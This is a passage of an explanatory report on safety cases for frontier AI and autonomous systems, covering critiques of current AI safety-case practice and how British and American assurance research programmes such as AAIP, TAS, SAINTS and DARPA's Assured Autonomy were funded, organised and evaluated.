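Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to adopt safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published sketches and templates. Feakins and colleagues compared this work with the older engineering practice and found that much of the AI work uses the term "safety case" but leaves out important parts of the method.

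Feakins and colleagues mainly object that these safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a model. The developer tests a finished model, finds no dangerous behaviour and argues that release is safe. In the older practice, the safety case would also cover earlier decisions, such as whether to change the training to limit the model's ability to help build biological weapons. They also criticise proposals for a separate safety case for each stage, such as initial training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

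They also find gaps in the reasoning. One template links evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument in between. Under Assurance 2.0, the developer would separate what the tests measured (the model failed a set of hacking tasks) from the conclusion (it poses no such risk). The step between them would need at least two side-claims, both open to serious doubt: that the tasks represent the attacks people might attempt, and that the testers got the best possible performance out of the model.

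The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases could harm developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They acknowledge that frontier AI testing is often rigorous, and would like it to become one part of a broader safety case.

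Lee and colleagues are less confident that traditional safety cases suit AI. A traditional safety case assumes that engineers specified what the system should do, but developers often discover what a large model can do only after training it. There may also be no reliable standard for judging the system. Their case study is an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Developers can compare it with existing human decisions, but nobody may ever have formally shown that those decisions were good enough. Showing that the system is "no worse" than people is therefore weak evidence that it is acceptable.

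These differences make it harder to list the hazards in advance, but the safety case should still cover development. If dangerous abilities can appear during training, the developer has more reason to record what it looked for at each stage and what it would do if it found something. The BIG argument already allows for a different kind of argument at the level of a general-purpose model.

A harder problem arises when a company builds its product on another company's model. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may update the model without notice. The product's safety case could then rest on tests of a model that is no longer in use, even if every claim in it was well supported on the day of approval. The company would need a contract requiring notice of changes, or the ability to keep using the version it tested.

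## How are research programmes on assuring autonomy funded and organised?

SACE, AMLAS and PRAISE all come from the University of York, where a safety charity has paid for much of the research on autonomous systems. The British government and the American military have funded similar work on very different terms. Four British programmes differ widely in size and structure:

| Programme | Period | Money | Organisation |
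|---|---|---|---|
| Assuring Autonomy International Programme | 2018–2023 | £12 million | York runs the programme and pays teams elsewhere to study particular systems |
| Centre for Assuring Autonomy | Since 2024 | £10 million announced | A university centre works directly with companies and regulators |
| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) | 2020–2024 | About £33 million | A hub coordinates six research groups, each with its own theme, and some later projects |
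| SAINTS | Since 2024 | A share of £117 million for 12 centres | PhD students from several disciplines train together |

### A charity and a university

In 2016 a review by Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, identified assurance and regulation as one of the biggest obstacles to using robots and autonomous systems. The University of York (2017) reports that the Foundation then pledged £10 million for the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) and that the university added £2 million. The programme's *AAIP Programme Overview* (2018) says that York's contribution was for management and leadership, and that other organisations were to do much of the work.

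Most of those organisations took part through demonstrators, projects in which a team studies how to assure a particular kind of system and publishes the lessons. Five new demonstrators shared just over £1.2 million in 2019, according to the University of York's *£1.2 million invested in research to build trust and confidence in robotics* (2019). One team, at the Australian National University, wanted to develop safety ratings for robots, similar to the crash-test ratings for cars. Another, from two American universities and York, studied how a car can safely return control to its driver. If all 26 of the programme's demonstrators received the same average as these five, about £240,000 each, they would have cost about £6 million, or half its budget.

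ASSIST, the study of call-handling software for the Welsh Ambulance Service, was one of these demonstrators. York researchers compared it with other demonstrators and now advise developers to analyse the whole workplace around an autonomous system, as the ASSIST team did. ASSIST influenced this advice, but that doesn't mean the ambulance service followed the team's recommendations or that patients benefited.

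In 2024 the programme became the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, whose research priorities are assurance after deployment, human-centric autonomy and governance. Published figures for its funding differ. The University of York's *£10 million pound Centre dedicated to safety assurance of AI and autonomy* (2024) gives £10 million. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* lists a grant of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028, but also calls the centre a £10 million partnership.

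The £13.9 million is most likely the Foundation's total contribution to the old programme and the new centre, with each £10 million figure referring to only one of them. If the Foundation paid its whole 2017 pledge, £3.9 million would remain for the new centre, and the other £6.1 million would have to come from other sources. These could include the university and a £2 million gift for scholarships from Irwin and Joan Jacobs. Neither York nor the Foundation gives a breakdown that would confirm this, but adding the two £10 million figures would almost certainly overstate what the Foundation gave.

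### A national programme

The TAS programme was almost three times as large. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes government research money through specialist councils, paid for it from its Strategic Priorities Fund. Published totals range from £33 million to £33.9 million, the figure in Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026), probably because of rounding and small budget changes.

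The universities of Southampton and Nottingham and King's College London ran the hub, which started in September 2020. Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub* mentions plans for seven research groups, or "nodes", but UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* lists six:

| Theme | Lead university |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Bristol |
| Governance and regulation | Edinburgh |
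| Resilience | York |
| Security | Lancaster |
| Trust | Heriot-Watt |
| Verifiability | Leicester |

Giving each node one theme lets specialists study it in depth, but a safety case must cover all the themes. If a self-driving taxi's detector misses cyclists at dusk, one node might prove that the software slows down whenever it is uncertain, another might study whether passengers trust the taxi too much, and a third might ask who is liable. Unless they study the same taxi, nobody may notice that the proof depends on a passenger being ready to take over. The hub was meant to make such connections. UKRI later added projects on responsibility, which spans several themes, and required them to work with the hub and nodes.

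The programme held a showcase of its results in 2024, and the security node published its final report that October. According to Technopolis, the Department for Transport used information from TAS in its 2025 Transport AI Action Plan.

### Training across disciplines

A project team usually disperses when its grant ends, but people trained across disciplines can take that experience to their next job. SAINTS, a doctoral centre at York, recruits graduates in computing, engineering, philosophy, law, sociology, economics and health sciences to study the safety of AI throughout a system's life. UKRI (2023) invited 32 outline proposals, including SAINTS, to the next stage of a competition, and SAINTS was one of the 12 centres that won funding. The first cohort, planned for September 2024, had 12 places.

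Applicants to the University of York's SAINTS CDT do not need to propose a research project at first. Those who pass the first stage attend a group event where staff assess how they collaborate, according to the university's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*. Successful applicants who can't program well enough attend a "bootcamp" before the course begins. This may teach a philosopher, for example, enough to ask an engineer what is missing from the training data.

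In May 2025 SAINTS advertised separately for law graduates and gave them 17 days to apply. This may mean the general competition had attracted too few lawyers. A centre that admitted the strongest applicants regardless of subject could easily end up with mostly computer scientists.

### Contracts and milestones

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, organises its programmes in phases with a definite technical goal. Its Assured Autonomy programme sought "continual assurance" for machines with learned components. *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a summary from the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, defines this as assurance that developers provide provisionally at design time, then keep checking and updating during operation. This is close to a dynamic safety case. Companies and universities worked in joint teams, and the first phase lasted 18 months,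 according to ExecutiveBiz's *Industry-University Research Teams Explore Autonomous Tech Safety Methods Under DARPA Program*.

ANSR, a later DARPA programme, combines machine learning with symbolic reasoning. DARPA's call for proposals includes rules for awarding procurement contracts, under which the government buys research as it would other services. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches ANSR program* describes three phases, which begin in gaming environments and end with a fully autonomous surveillance mission in a live military exercise. A separate laboratory at Johns Hopkins University tests what the other teams build. At York, by contrast, the centre that ran the demonstrators also published the review of their impact.

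Separate testing makes it harder for a team to exaggerate its success. But milestones work best when the funder can define success in advance. Funders can use a flight exercise to check whether an aircraft keeps a safe distance from obstacles, but not to decide who should bear the remaining risk. Questions of law and ethics therefore fit more easily into the British programmes.

### What helps people work together?

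Specialists who study the same case can disagree about specifics. In the sepsis research, clinicians could tell engineers which doses were dangerous, and engineers could show clinicians how often the software recommended them. Working on one system also made the technical and legal problems hard to separate. Lawton, who co-wrote the study of abrupt dose changes, was later lead author of the paper on clinicians as "liability sinks".

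A PhD student supervised jointly by a computer scientist and a lawyer might learn early that a proposed explanation of the software's decisions would not help a court. Students in SAINTS can also get mentors from its partner organisations, including regulators. A regulator can tell researchers early what evidence it would accept, so that they don't spend three years producing evidence it would reject. However, the regulator may later find it harder to reject a method it helped to develop.

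Another programme in the Strategic Priorities Fund, on bacterial plant diseases, used government expertise without giving officials control of the science. The environment department and the Scottish government rated proposals for relevance to policy, while scientists separately rated their quality. The proposals that scientists rated highest were also relevant to policy. A transport regulator could rate proposals about driverless cars in the same way.

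Money for coordination also matters. The fund's climate programme paid a team of "champions" to connect more than 50 projects and gave them a small budget to combine results. Technopolis found that research councils were less possessive about the fund's money because it did not come from any one council's budget.

Choosing which teams to fund is harder. *Final Evaluation of the UKRI Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF)* (Rosemberg, Brown and Yordanova, 2026) reports that some reviewers declined to assess interdisciplinary proposals because they were not experts in every field involved. In response, the fund's food programme told reviewers that a proposal could be excellent as a whole without being excellent in every discipline.

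### Time, careers and data

Interdisciplinary teams need time to learn each other's methods, and Technopolis suggests that their grants may need to be several months longer. The terms of the TAS responsibility projects made extra time difficult to get. UKRI fixed the start date at 1 January 2022, ruled out extensions except in exceptional circumstances, and made universities pay for any overrun. The partners also had to agree on resources and intellectual property before research began, a step that Technopolis found often delays projects with many partners. Strict terms help a funder control spending, but they favour teams whose members already know each other.

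Academic careers also discourage interdisciplinary work. In an evaluation of Living with Machines, a project by historians and data scientists under the same fund, nearly all respondents mentioned that it is hard to get a job with mainly interdisciplinary publications. The team published in traditional journals to protect its members' careers. A philosopher who spends two years improving a hazard analysis may similarly need to write a separate philosophy paper to get credit, and the engineers who most need the argument might never read that paper.

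Companies control much of the most useful evidence. York says SAINTS has more than 30 partners, which have committed to providing support such as real-world data and case studies. The TAS terms barred collaboration agreements that would prevent researchers from publishing their results in the usual academic way. But neither arrangement can make a company share its worst failures, especially if it fears liability, as the SMIRK partners did. An agreement would be more useful if it specified which records researchers could see, including records of failures, and let them publish their findings without the company's approval.

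### Can funders and partners be independent?

The main funder of York's centre, Lloyd's Register Foundation, has a commercial connection to assurance, although York calls the centre "neutral, independent, and trusted". The foundation owns Lloyd's Register Group, a business that inspects ships and advises on their safety. The two work together on what the foundation's *Report and financial statements 30 June 2025* (2025) calls a shared mission. The business might gain customers if regulators required detailed safety cases for autonomous ships.

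This doesn't show that the Foundation has influenced York's findings. York also publishes its guidance for free, so competitors can use it. The greater danger is that research on some questions never gets funded, such as whether most safety activities are worth their cost. A charity whose subsidiary sells safety services may be less eager than other funders to pay for a study that could find they aren't worth the money.

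Partners can have similar interests. In *TIGARS*, Adelard, an assurance consultancy, describes a demonstrator it led on gaps in the assurance of autonomous road vehicles, with money from York's programme and a British security agency. A consultancy is well placed to find such gaps because it sees how companies work, but it may also profit from filling them. York invites prospective SAINTS partners to "demonstrate your commitment" to safe AI. A company could advertise its partnership without changing any of its products, and students who hope to work there might hesitate to say so.

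The best protection is for people with no stake in a method to test it. This has been difficult so far, since the developers of SACE and AMLAS had some part in the glovebox and SMIRK studies.

### Outputs and effects

The University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* reports 169 peer-reviewed papers, more than 1,000 people trained, and contributions to 14 research, regulatory and standards publications. The Foundation's annual report says the demonstrators helped partners understand and tackle the problem of assurance. These totals measure the programme's activity, but not how many developers changed a design or how many hazards they removed as a result. The university and the funder also both have reason to present the programme as a success.

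TAS has had more outside scrutiny, although UKRI commissioned the evaluation, which covers the whole £831 million fund and not only TAS. Technopolis and its partners consulted more than 280 people for this final evaluation and analysed publications from across the fund's 34 programmes. They had expected to use 12 final impact evaluations of individual programmes, but only five were ready by April 2025.

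One measure compares how varied the authors' backgrounds are with the world average for similar papers, which is set at 1. Papers from the fund scored 1.35, compared with 1.10 for UKRI papers in general, but the same researchers' earlier papers scored about 1.33. The fund seems mainly to have attracted people who already worked across disciplines, a possibility that Technopolis acknowledges. One TAS project, Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, scored 3.3 on a similar measure for research teams. That score is based on what five team members had published before, so it is weak evidence of how well they worked together.

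There is better evidence that officials read the research. Policy documents cited the fund's papers 1.71 times as often as the average British paper, compared with 1.20 times for UKRI papers in general. The main example for TAS itself is the Transport AI Action Plan. Technopolis found no empirical evidence yet that any of the programmes had benefited society more widely, and considers it too early to expect any.

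Waiting longer may not solve this problem, because accidents are rare and many other things affect them. A funder could pay ten teams to develop the same component with AMLAS and ten to develop it with their usual methods, then ask a separate laboratory to look for dangerous failures, as DARPA does. This would test AMLAS much better than another 20 demonstrators would. At £240,000 a team, it would cost £4.8 million, or 40% of the budget of York's original programme.
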